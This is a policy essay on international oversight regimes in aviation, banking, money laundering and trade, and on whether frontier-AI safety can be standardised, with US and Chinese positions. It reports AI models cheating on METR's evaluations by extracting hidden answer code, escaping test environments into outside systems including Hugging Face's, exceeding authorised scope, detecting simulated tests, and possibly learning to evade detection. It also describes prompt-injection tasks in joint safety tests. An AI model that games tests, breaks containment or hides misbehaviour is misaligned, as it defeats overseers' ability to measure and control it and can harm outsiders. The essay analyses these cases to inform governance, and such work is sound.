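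In December 2025 the European Commission decided to add Russia to the EU's separate list of high-risk countries, which requires European banks to make extra checks. The EU had found a similar way around the deadlock at Wassenaar. The listing probably has little practical effect, because sanctions had already cut off most of the business those checks would cover.

### Banking rules without legal force

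The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision brings together central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions. It sets minimum standards for capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses before its depositors or taxpayers do. The committee decides by consensus, and under its charter its decisions have no legal force. Members promise to write the standards into their own rules by an agreed date.

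Since 2012 the Basel Committee has reviewed whether its members' banking rules follow its standards. A team from other members compares the national rules with the Basel text, line by line, and estimates how much each departure affects banks' capital. The committee then publishes one of four grades: compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant.

In December 2014 the Basel Committee graded the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant" and those of the United States "largely compliant". Most parts of the EU's rules met the standard or came close. The EU received the lower grade mainly because it let banks hold less capital against loans to small companies and exempted many derivatives contracts from a charge for the risk that the other party's credit would weaken. These exceptions served European interests, because small companies in Europe depend more on bank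 loans than American ones do.

The grade showed publicly how far the EU had departed from the agreement, but the EU kept its exceptions and in 2019 even extended the discount to more lending to small companies. Investors did not abandon European banks, and no other member shut them out.

A larger test followed when the committee agreed the final part of the Basel III reforms in December 2017. Big banks can use their own models to calculate their risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital they need, and supervisors suspected that some models were too optimistic. Under the new rules, the figure a bank used could not be lower than 72.5% of the result from a standard formula. If the formula gave $100 billion and the bank's model gave $60 billion, the bank would have to use $72.5 billion. Members were due to start applying the package in January 2023, after a one-year delay because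 of the pandemic.

US regulators did not propose their version until July 2023. They estimated that it would raise large banks' capital requirements by about 16% overall. The banks fought it with lobbying and television advertisements. In September 2024, the Federal Reserve official in charge outlined a softer version that would raise requirements for the biggest banks by about 9%. At the end of 2025, almost three years after the Basel deadline, the United States still had no final rule, and its regulators were preparing a new proposal for 2026.

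The delay spread to other members. Britain postponed its start date to January 2027, saying it wanted to know what the United States would do. The EU began applying most of the package in January 2025 but put off the trading rules until 2027, so that its banks would not be at a disadvantage to American ones. Canada started on time but stopped raising its minimum towards 72.5% in 2025. As in the Prisoners' Dilemma, no government wanted its banks to bear the cost while their competitors did not.

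The Basel Committee could do nothing about the American delay except report it. The delay did not necessarily make American banks less safe, because the United States already had its own limits on banks' use of models, and some of its other capital rules are stricter than the Basel minimum.

The Basel Committee's first capital agreement, in 1988, was backed by an implied threat to restrict access to major financial centres. In 1987 the United States and Britain announced a common capital standard and suggested that they might apply it to foreign banks in New York and London. Japanese and other banks needed access to those centres, so their governments soon agreed to a wider deal. Today, governments that might want to put similar pressure on the United States cannot shut out American banks without hurting their own economies.

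### Voluntary standards in trade law

Under the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade, a government needs a good reason to depart from a relevant international standard. Under Article 2.4, it may do so if the standard would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate aim such as safety. Article 2.5 gives governments an incentive to follow the standard. If a regulation pursues such an aim and follows the standard, WTO judges presume that it does not create an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

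A voluntary standard can therefore be used to judge a country's rules in a trade dispute. Suppose a country bans a product that meets an ISO standard. The exporter's government can complain, and if the two governments cannot settle, a WTO panel decides whether the standard is relevant, whether the country based its rule on it, and, if not, whether it had a good reason. If the country loses and will not change its rule, the WTO can authorise the exporter's government to raise tariffs on that country's goods.

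Peru tested this in a dispute over tinned fish. A 1989 European regulation reserved the name "sardines" for one species, *Sardina pilchardus*, which lives mainly around the coasts of Europe and North Africa. Peru's fishermen catch *Sardinops sagax*. A Codex standard allowed companies to sell that species as sardines if the label added a country, a region, the species or its common name, as in "Pacific sardines". Peru complained that the European regulation ignored the standard.

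The European Community replied, among other things, that only standards adopted by consensus counted, and that nobody had shown that Codex had adopted this one that way. The WTO's Appellate Body rejected this argument in September 2002. It relied on a note in the agreement, which says that the international standardisation community bases its standards on consensus but that the agreement also covers documents "not based on consensus". It also found that Peru had shown the Codex standard to be effective and appropriate for protecting consumers, since a fuller label would show them which fish they were buying. The Community changed its rules the following year to let Peruvian companies use the name with the species added.

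The ruling means that a government can lose a vote in a standards body and later have the resulting standard used against it in a trade dispute. It also weakens the protection that a consensus rule seems to offer, because a government that refuses to agree cannot assume that the text will have no legal effect on it.

Later case law leaves some doubt about how far this goes. In 2012, in a dispute over "dolphin-safe" labels for tuna, the Appellate Body gave more weight to the WTO committee's principles for international standards. It held that a standard did not count as international because new countries could join the body behind it only by invitation. Standards from other bodies with closed membership would probably fail for the same reason. The principles also include consensus, so a future panel might look more closely at how members adopted a text.

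Even a valid benchmark does not always change policy. The United States and Canada challenged the EU's ban on hormone-treated beef and won in 1998, mainly because the EU lacked an adequate risk assessment, which governments need in order to set stricter limits than Codex. The ban was popular, and the EU kept it, accepting American tariffs on $116.8 million of its exports a year from 1999, along with smaller Canadian ones. It settled the dispute with the United States in 2009 by offering a larger quota for beef from untreated cattle.

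The consensus rule has since damaged the WTO's enforcement system. Members appoint the Appellate Body's judges by consensus, so the United States was able to block new appointments until, in December 2019, too few judges remained to hear a case. A government that loses before a panel can now stop the ruling from taking effect by filing an appeal that nobody can hear. The EU, China and some other members have agreed to use arbitration among themselves instead, but the United States has not joined them.

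### Who imposes the cost

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) identifies a common pattern in ICAO, IMO and FATF and proposes copying it for AI. An international body checks whether a government supervises its industry properly, and other governments make access to their markets depend on the result. Banking and trade follow a looser version of this.

| Field | Who judges compliance | Who imposes the cost | What a government can lose |
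|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | ICAO's auditors, and separately the US and EU authorities | The US and EU authorities | Its airlines' access to foreign airports |
| Money laundering | Experts from other governments, then FATF's members | Mostly banks and investors | Foreign capital and banking links |
| Banking | Experts from other Basel members | Investors and foreign regulators, if anyone | Confidence in its banks, and their access abroad |
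| Trade | WTO panels | The government that won the case | Its exporters' access to a foreign market |

Governments find it easier to agree when measurement is kept separate from punishment. A government may accept auditors who can only publish a score, even if it would not accept an international body that could ground its airlines. Once the score is public, others can act on it without further consensus. The FAA, for example, downgraded Mexico's safety rating without asking ICAO's members for permission.

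How much a penalty hurts the enforcer matters at least as much as the quality of the audit. The EU can credibly threaten to ban an unsafe airline because a ban protects European passengers and does the EU little harm. A bank that drops a risky customer protects itself from a fine. Higher tariffs on European goods, by contrast, also hurt the Americans who buy them. The problem is worse with capital rules, since excluding the largest American banks could do more harm than their capital shortfall.

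Public opinion can reinforce the pressure. In a survey reported by Kurzy.cz, only 8% of Europeans said they would book a flight with an airline on the EU's list. However, survey answers are weak evidence of behavior, and half of the respondents had not heard of the list.

### Does the pressure fall only on weak states?

Critics argue that these arrangements discipline small and poor countries but not powerful ones, and much of the record supports them. More than 80% of the airlines on the EU's list in June 2026 came from the 16 countries with inadequate oversight, which have included Afghanistan, Libya, Nepal and Sudan. Most places on FATF's grey list are low- or middle-income countries, and Lagarda and Verastegui found the fall in inflows concentrated in emerging and developing economies. The EU and the United States ignored or delayed Basel rules they had helped to write.

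Poor countries often have weaker aviation supervision. ICAO found that 45% of states do not ensure that their aviation or accident investigation authorities can recruit and keep enough qualified staff, and 35% lack an effective way to fund safety oversight. Airline bans that followed the evidence perfectly would still fall mostly on poor countries, so unequal results do not by themselves prove unfair treatment.

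A fairer test is to look at a powerful state with the same fault. In 2016 FATF gave the United States its lowest grade for company ownership rules, because criminals could easily hide behind American shell companies. One bad grade would not have put any country on the grey list. Congress later passed a law requiring companies to report their owners, and FATF raised the grade in 2024. A year later, the US Treasury exempted American companies from it. A small offshore centre that reversed a reform so soon after an upgrade would have good reason to fear that foreign banks would stop dealing with it, but few banks can stop dealing with the United States.

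Stronger states have sometimes faced penalties. FATF has grey-listed South Africa and Turkey, both members, as well as Bulgaria and Monaco. The FAA downgraded Mexico, a neighbour of the United States and one of its largest trading partners. The EU listed 21 Russian airlines in 2022, according to Travel Tomorrow, after Russia let them fly foreign-owned aircraft without valid airworthiness certificates. But EU sanctions had already closed European airspace to those airlines, so the listing had little further effect.

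The sardines case is better evidence against the critics, since Peru forced the EU to change a law. Peru had a legal claim that did not depend on the size of its market, and the EU lost little by changing the law. The beef case shows that the EU would not give way as easily on a policy its voters cared about.

Governments can also act against a powerful state's product without waiting for an international body. In March 2019, after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, China grounded the aircraft. The EU and many other governments followed while the FAA still considered it safe to fly, and the United States grounded it on 13 March, two days after China. The governments that moved first controlled their own airspace and had an obvious safety reason to ban the aircraft from it, and Boeing needed their markets.

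In 2024 FATF tried to answer its critics by changing its criteria to focus on its own members, high-income countries and places with large financial sectors. It now puts the least developed countries under active review only if they pose a significant risk, and normally gives them two years to improve instead of one. This should spare some governments a penalty for problems they lack the staff to solve, but it does not make banks more willing to cut off a rich country.

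Help with inspection addresses the lack of capacity more directly. Some small states pool their aviation inspectors in regional organisations, and ICAO assesses these organisations on request. In October 2024, it completed the first assessment under its revised programme, which covered an agency that serves East Africa. A state that delegates this work remains responsible for safety, so it still needs enough experts of its own to understand what the regional inspectors tell it.

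## Can the safety of frontier AI be written as a common standard yet?

ICAO's auditors can compare Nigeria with Mexico because they ask every government the same questions and mark the answers the same way. A safety standard for frontier models would need similarly consistent tests, so that two competent laboratories examining the same model would reach roughly the same result. In two evaluations in the summer of 2026, a single model got very different results depending on how the testers ran or scored the test.

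### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, measures a model's "50% time horizon". It gives the model software tasks that would take a skilled person varying amounts of time, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the horizon refers to human working time. A model with a ten-hour horizon might finish a ten-hour task in minutes, but would fail about half of such tasks.

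METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
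|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given; far beyond the reliable range |

Scoring cheating as a failure seems fair because a model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the work. The case for scoring it as a success is that the model might have solved the task honestly if cheating had been impossible, and that the skill needed to break into a test is relevant to security. Excluding the attempts in which the model cheated avoids the problems with both methods, but it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

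METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. Its tests also contain few tasks long enough to test the strongest models. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, and METR regards measurements in that range as unreliable.

A committee could agree on a capability threshold and still disagree about whether a model had reached it. Suppose a standard required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon of at least 40 hours. Sol would fall below that threshold on METR's usual method and above it on the other two. If the threshold were 100 hours, Sol would reach it only if cheating counted as success.

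METR judged that Sol did not meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. Because Sol's time horizon was so uncertain, METR based this judgement on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The judgement was probably reasonable, but a government that distrusted METR or OpenAI could not have checked it by repeating one agreed test.

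### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, set the human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public.

*GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two scores on ARC-AGI-3 on 3 September 2026, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that presents the benchmark's games to the model and returns its moves. According to ARC Prize, which ran the tests, the Standard harness is the same for every company's models and let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra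 on ARC-AGI-3*). The Provider Adapter harness used features designed by OpenAI to also preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations.

The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning effort setting did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% under the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best result under the Standard harness, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The higher scores also cost less to produce.

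OpenAI had complained about the test five weeks earlier. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% when OpenAI turned on the same two features. The official harness had discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model kept losing what it had learned. OpenAI had a commercial interest in a set-up that suited its products, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support OpenAI's technical point.

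ARC Prize now publishes scores from both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. It defends the Standard harness as the fairer way to compare companies, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model performs with its developer's own tools. Mixing the two can mislead, as in a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter and Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. TNW admitted that its launch coverage had made this mistake.

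If a standard set a threshold at 80%, Astra would cross it with one harness and stay well below it with the other. A safety regulator would have good reason to use the harness that gives the higher score, because customers and criminals can use its features too. Companies without similar features might prefer the neutral harness, and a company close to the threshold would prefer whichever gave it the lower score. The choice of method would therefore create a distributional conflict.

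### What the AI institutes have tested together

Government AI institutes have been trying to solve such problems since November 2024, when they set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In late 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). China is not a member. Britain coordinates the network, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

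The network develops and shares testing methods. Its members have published three joint exercises: a pilot in November 2024, a test of safeguards in several languages in February 2025, and a test of AI agents in July 2025.

In the February exercise, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) tested two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The tests covered five kinds of harm: privacy breaches, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property violations, and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. Human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, except on privacy, where they were weaker in English.

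The institutes also used a third model to mark the responses. Its marks differed from the human reviewers' on 18.9% of the Japanese responses and 15% of the Telugu ones. It often accepted answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help.

Some disagreements came from differences between countries. Canada's institute judged the Cantonese responses by Canadian law. One question was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada. A correctly translated question could therefore still test the wrong thing, and the same response could be acceptable in one country but not in another.

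The July exercise gave models tools and asked them to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two strands. The first covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. A model could fail by obeying a criminal request, following a malicious instruction hidden in a file, or refusing a harmless task.

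The larger of the two models passed about 33–57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one passed 14–35%. With only 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and the institutes tested each model just once in each language.

Two models acted as judges in this exercise, and they disagreed with human reviewers more often than the judge in the earlier exercise had. Depending on the language, one disagreed on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%. Both were usually more lenient than the human reviewers, but stricter in Mandarin. A laboratory that replaced its human reviewers with these models to save money would therefore report its own models as safer in most languages.

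The second strand tested hacking skills on two collections of security puzzles. Changing the prompt or removing a tool made little difference to the results. Raising the "temperature", a setting that makes a model's output more random, reduced the success rate of one model but not the other. (UK AISI's online summary attributes the effect to the wrong model.)

The number of attempts also affected the results. On about half of the tasks in the easier collection, each model succeeded on some of its ten attempts and failed on others. A standard that averaged the attempts would give a much lower score than one that counted a task as solved after a single success, yet a real attacker may need only one success. The scores may also understate the models' ability, because UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the models ran into technical faults on 13–40% of the tasks they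 failed.

The institutes changed their methods during and after the exercises. After the February exercise, they added the second judge and moved the judges' verdicts out of the human reviewers' main worksheet so the verdicts wouldn't influence the reviewers. During the July exercise, they rewrote the judges' instructions, which had listed ways to fail but not ways to pass. They also recommended agreeing in advance on how to mark ambiguous tasks, such as sending a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

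Not every member could have repeated the tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) compared the institutes' documented roles in all three exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysis. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the July exercise, but neither Kenya nor Canada is recorded as having run a model in any of the three. The United States did not take part in the July exercise, although the cybersecurity strand used American software. Adan and colleagues could not tell whether Canada and Kenya had chosen their roles, and found no later exercise.

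The network has since moved from testing to written guidance. In February 2026 it published a list of agreed practices and open questions on automated testing, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. In July it completed its first best practice document (NAAIMES, 2026), which is for independent evaluators and builds on NIST guidance. The document covers how to choose a benchmark, keep settings and scoring comparable, draw out a model's full ability, and keep logs. A standards committee could use it as a first draft on methods. However, the ten institutes have not yet shown that they can all run the same test on a frontier model and get matching results.

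### Nine doublings in three years

Even a good test could be out of date by the time a committee approved it. Suppose the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, roughly in line with recent estimates. A project that used all of ISO's 36-month limit would span nine doublings:

36 ÷ 4 = 9, and 2⁹ = 512

If models could complete one-hour tasks when the committee started, they could complete 512-hour tasks, or about 13 weeks of full-time human work, when it finished. If the committee also used its 12-month extension, they could complete 4,096-hour tasks.

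This calculation assumes a trend, and the result depends heavily on that assumption. If the doubling time were seven months, the factor over three years would be about 35. Progress could also slow or accelerate, and METR's tests cannot confirm horizons of hundreds of hours. Task length is only a rough guide to danger, since a short task in biology might do more harm than a long one in accounting.

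Disputes over scoring can change an estimate as much as a long delay would. Sol's highest estimate was about 24 times its lowest, which on the same assumption equals roughly 18 months of progress.

ISO's members normally have 12 weeks just to vote on whether to start a project, and recent scores have risen sharply in less time than that. Sol scored 7.8% with the Standard harness, and Astra scored 62.7% with the same harness about ten weeks after METR reported on Sol.

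The main reply is that a standard can leave out the numbers that change fastest. It could set methods and duties: testing before release, keeping full records, reporting results under each way of counting cheating, and using both a neutral harness and the developer's own. A smaller group could then update the thresholds in a separate list. The parties to the Montreal Protocol did something similar when they brought forward phase-out dates without renegotiating the treaty. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also wants testing practice and tools to advance alongside longer-term standards.

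This would solve much of the timing problem but not the political one. The threshold determines when a company has to act, so governments would care a great deal about who updated it and whether one member could block a change. ISO/IEC 42001 avoids that dispute by letting each company set its own criteria.

Methods also become outdated, though more slowly. The tasks in METR's collection became too short to test the best models. A lasting standard would probably have to describe what a good test needs, such as enough tasks well above the threshold, instead of naming a particular benchmark. That would leave more to the evaluator's judgement and make results harder to compare.

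### Which standards could come first?

The possible subjects for an AI safety standard differ in how much secret information they involve, how much money is at stake and how easily outsiders could check compliance. The table lists five, roughly from easiest to hardest to agree on.

| Subject | Secrecy | Commercial stakes | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report formats | Reports can leave out sensitive details | Low for a format, higher for a duty to report | Easy to check a report, hard to find a missing one |
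| Containment of test environments | Inspectors would see security arrangements | Extra cost and slower testing | Inspectors can examine the barriers and try to break them |
| Evaluator access | Evaluators may see unreleased models and private reasoning | Risk of leaks, delays and bad publicity | Evaluators know what they received, but not always what was withheld |
| Capability thresholds | Some test questions have to stay secret | Crossing a threshold could delay a release | Depends on tests that experts still dispute |
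| Limits on training | Plans and data centres are closely guarded | Could cost a company or country its lead | Requires monitoring of chips and data centres |

For incident reports, having a common format matters much more than which format countries choose, and few countries have much of a reporting system to adapt. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report with Chinese and British co-leads, assessed public evidence on 24 countries. Six had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, and seven had such arrangements for sharing risk information and cases across borders or holding joint exercises. The assessment may have missed confidential government channels.

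Members would still have to decide what counts as an incident. The World Internet Conference report limits the term to events with consequences such as injury, property loss or disruption to infrastructure. A model that broke out of a test but did no damage might not count, so a useful format would need a category for near misses. Deciding who must file a report would be harder, because a company that reported honestly could look more dangerous than one that kept quiet.

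Several cases in 2026 strengthened the argument for a standard on containment. Models under test reached computer systems outside their test environments, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A standard could require developers to isolate such tests from the internet, record all network traffic and prove that they can stop a test quickly. An outside team could check these measures without learning how the developer trained the model.

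As part of its response to the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI created a test of whether a model exceeds its authorised scope when given a difficult or impossible task. Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra did so in none. This is a large improvement, but a good score on OpenAI's own test does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere, so the barriers would still matter.

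Strict isolation can make a test less realistic. In their July exercise, the institutes used simulated tools for the fraud tasks to avoid harming anyone. Some models produced text saying that they were in a simulation, and a model that detects this may behave differently than it would in real use. Even so, developers have a strong shared interest in containment, since an escape can harm outsiders and damage the whole industry's reputation.

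Standards for evaluator access would require companies to reveal more of their secrets. For the Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw step-by-step reasoning. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account before publication. METR said this review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

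Adan and colleagues describe an existing template for such a standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independent evaluation. Evaluators must be free to put open-ended queries to the model, have enough computing power and time, and control the methods and the presentation of results. Companies could probably accept the other conditions more easily than this control. Governments might also object to foreign evaluators examining an unreleased model with military uses.

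Evaluators may need deeper access in future. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was fairly easy to see. If a later model appeared to behave much better, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection, and evaluators would need access to the developer's internal systems to rule that out.

Capability thresholds have the scoring problem, and their test questions also need to be kept secret. If a standard published the questions, developers could train models on them, and questions about biological weapons or hacking could help criminals. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's AI institute recommends giving readers enough information to understand and trust a result. As UK AISI summarises the advice, evaluators should explain their purpose and methods but withhold dangerous details. Governments that could not see the questions would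 have to trust whoever wrote them, and the NSA's failure to win approval for its ciphers suggests that some would refuse.

A threshold could also create a Prisoners' Dilemma, since a developer could gain time on its competitors by using a more generous scoring rule.

Limits on training are easier to define than thresholds based on ability, because they can be set by the amount of computation used. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains that governments often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained it, so they use computing power as a proxy. He cites a figure of 10²⁶ operations. He proposes that companies notify governments before large training runs and submit risk assessments later. Auditors would receive reports on how the largest data centres were used, and might send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips.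 A chip that did not respond in time might be working on an undeclared run.

Belfield thought this feasible because only five to ten companies could afford such training, and many steps in making the chips have only one to three suppliers worldwide. His argument assumes that progress will continue to depend mainly on computing power. Better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would let a developer build a dangerous model less visibly. The limit would also need updating. Belfield thought a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 2,000 times the threshold, was possible by 2030.

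The greater obstacle is that a binding limit on training would stop companies from building models, whereas the other standards mainly affect how they test, report and release them. A country that complied while a rival trained in secret could fall behind economically and militarily. It would therefore want intrusive inspections of the rival's data centres, and would have to accept the same inspections of its own.

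## Which governments want a common AI safety body, and which do not?

The United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading models, did not sign the September 2026 call for an international AI institution. Yet both accept part of what such a body would do. They have agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents, the United States helps write common testing methods, and China has proposed its own international AI organisation.

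### The September call

Finland and Norway led the *Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. It asks companies to adopt transparent safety protocols that include mandatory tests before release, and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. It also asks UN member states to explore creating an institution.

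The call commits its signatories to very little. The institution would "enable verification", which could mean anything from inspecting laboratories to publishing a test method. The call gives it no power to stop a model that crosses a capability threshold, and does not specify who would set the thresholds or how members would vote. A government could therefore sign the call and later insist on a veto. The demand for mandatory testing is addressed to companies, with no request that parliaments write it into law.

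On 21 September, the list published by Finland's president had 22 names, from 20 countries and the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The call is open to new endorsements, so another government may have joined, or the higher figure may count Finland twice because both its president and its prime minister signed.

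The signatories include Germany, Spain, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Canada and Germany are the only G7 countries among them, and Singapore is the only ASEAN member. Five of the ten members of the international testing network signed: Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore. Together the signatories could afford a respectable testing body, but it would have no authority over the leading developers.

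### The United States

The American government objects most to an international body with authority over AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that his country totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". He argued that progress would come from sovereign nations cooperating, not from bureaucratic management.

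The Council held another meeting on AI on 23 September 2026. That weekend, after a summit with Xi Jinping in Washington, President Trump gave reporters a more competitive reason for his reluctance, saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it led China by at least a year and wanted to stay ahead. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also quotes him as saying, "I'm not looking to open it up."

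Trump's desire to protect the US lead in AI is harder to accommodate than Kratsios's distrust of UN bureaucracy. A government that distrusts the UN might still join a small technical body outside it, but one protecting its lead has reason to resist any arrangement that shows foreigners how its best models work, whoever runs it.

At home, the administration relies on voluntary commitments from companies. On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "Super Intelligence" being the president's preferred term for AI. The companies accepted internal controls and outside audits, but nobody can enforce the accord in court.

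The accord may already have had some effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire examine its internal systems, and that it linked this work to its commitments under the accord. Depending on the evaluation, the assessors can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of a model saved during training. METR will study the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. METR had much less access when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the accord was not the only pressure on OpenAI, because California sued the company over its safety record in the same week. OpenAI also made the agreements with its assessors itself.

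The US government's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is part of the Commerce Department. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that it has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research, and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this will let politics or the industry's wishes shape the findings, while others hope it will bring the centre more attention and money. Even if the United States supports common tests in principle, it may have few people to run them.

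### China

China has asked for international AI governance more often than the United States has, and prefers to pursue it through the UN. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for testing based on a system's level of risk and supported talks within the UN framework on an international institution to govern AI. As written, these proposals are close to what Finland and Norway requested three years later.

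In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with a provisional headquarters in Shanghai. Chinese officials said it would help developing countries use AI and align national rules and technical standards more closely, while respecting policy differences between countries. President Xi Jinping was still seeking support for it that autumn at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in South Korea. The proposal emphasized sharing the technology much more than restraining it, and did not offer foreign inspectors access to Chinese laboratories.

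China has reasons to prefer bodies that are open to every country. It belongs to neither the G7 nor the testing network, and many developing countries share its complaint that a few rich states and companies control the technology. American limits on chip exports sharpen that complaint. They also give the United States reason to be suspicious, because a country that is behind gains more than the leader from rules that slow everyone down or spread knowledge. We cannot tell from either argument whether China would accept verification of its own models if the United States did too.

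In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two AI resolutions by consensus, an American-led one on safe and trustworthy AI and a Chinese-led one on helping countries build AI skills. The two governments could agree because neither resolution was binding or required anyone to open a laboratory to inspection.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China had held one formal round of talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, before Trump and Xi revived the idea. At their September 2026 summit, the two leaders agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue in November about AI's risks and benefits. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the White House said both leaders had accepted the term "super intelligence" for the subject of the dialogue, while the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

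US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out what he expected from the dialogue on 10 November. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the two sides would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command of them, and would have a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

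Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the main result on AI was an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use the technology, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He referred to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions", so it is unclear whether the agreement covers a single drone strike. It appears to go further than the agreement Joe Biden and Xi reached in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

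The Chinese account is more general. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. In the remarks AsiaOne carried, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He did not return to the exchange on testing or the alert channel.

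Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing objected. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that starting with something easy could build trust. The two presidents plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

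The alert channel is the part most likely to last. If an escaped American model attacked a Chinese network, both governments would want Beijing to know quickly that it was an accident, and a warning need not reveal how the model works. But a government may delay a warning because sending it means admitting that a developer under its supervision has lost control of a model. A channel between Washington and Beijing would also leave out other affected countries, such as Australia, where a government website was involved in one of the incidents that companies disclosed after the Hugging Face attack.

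### The UN's panel and dialogue

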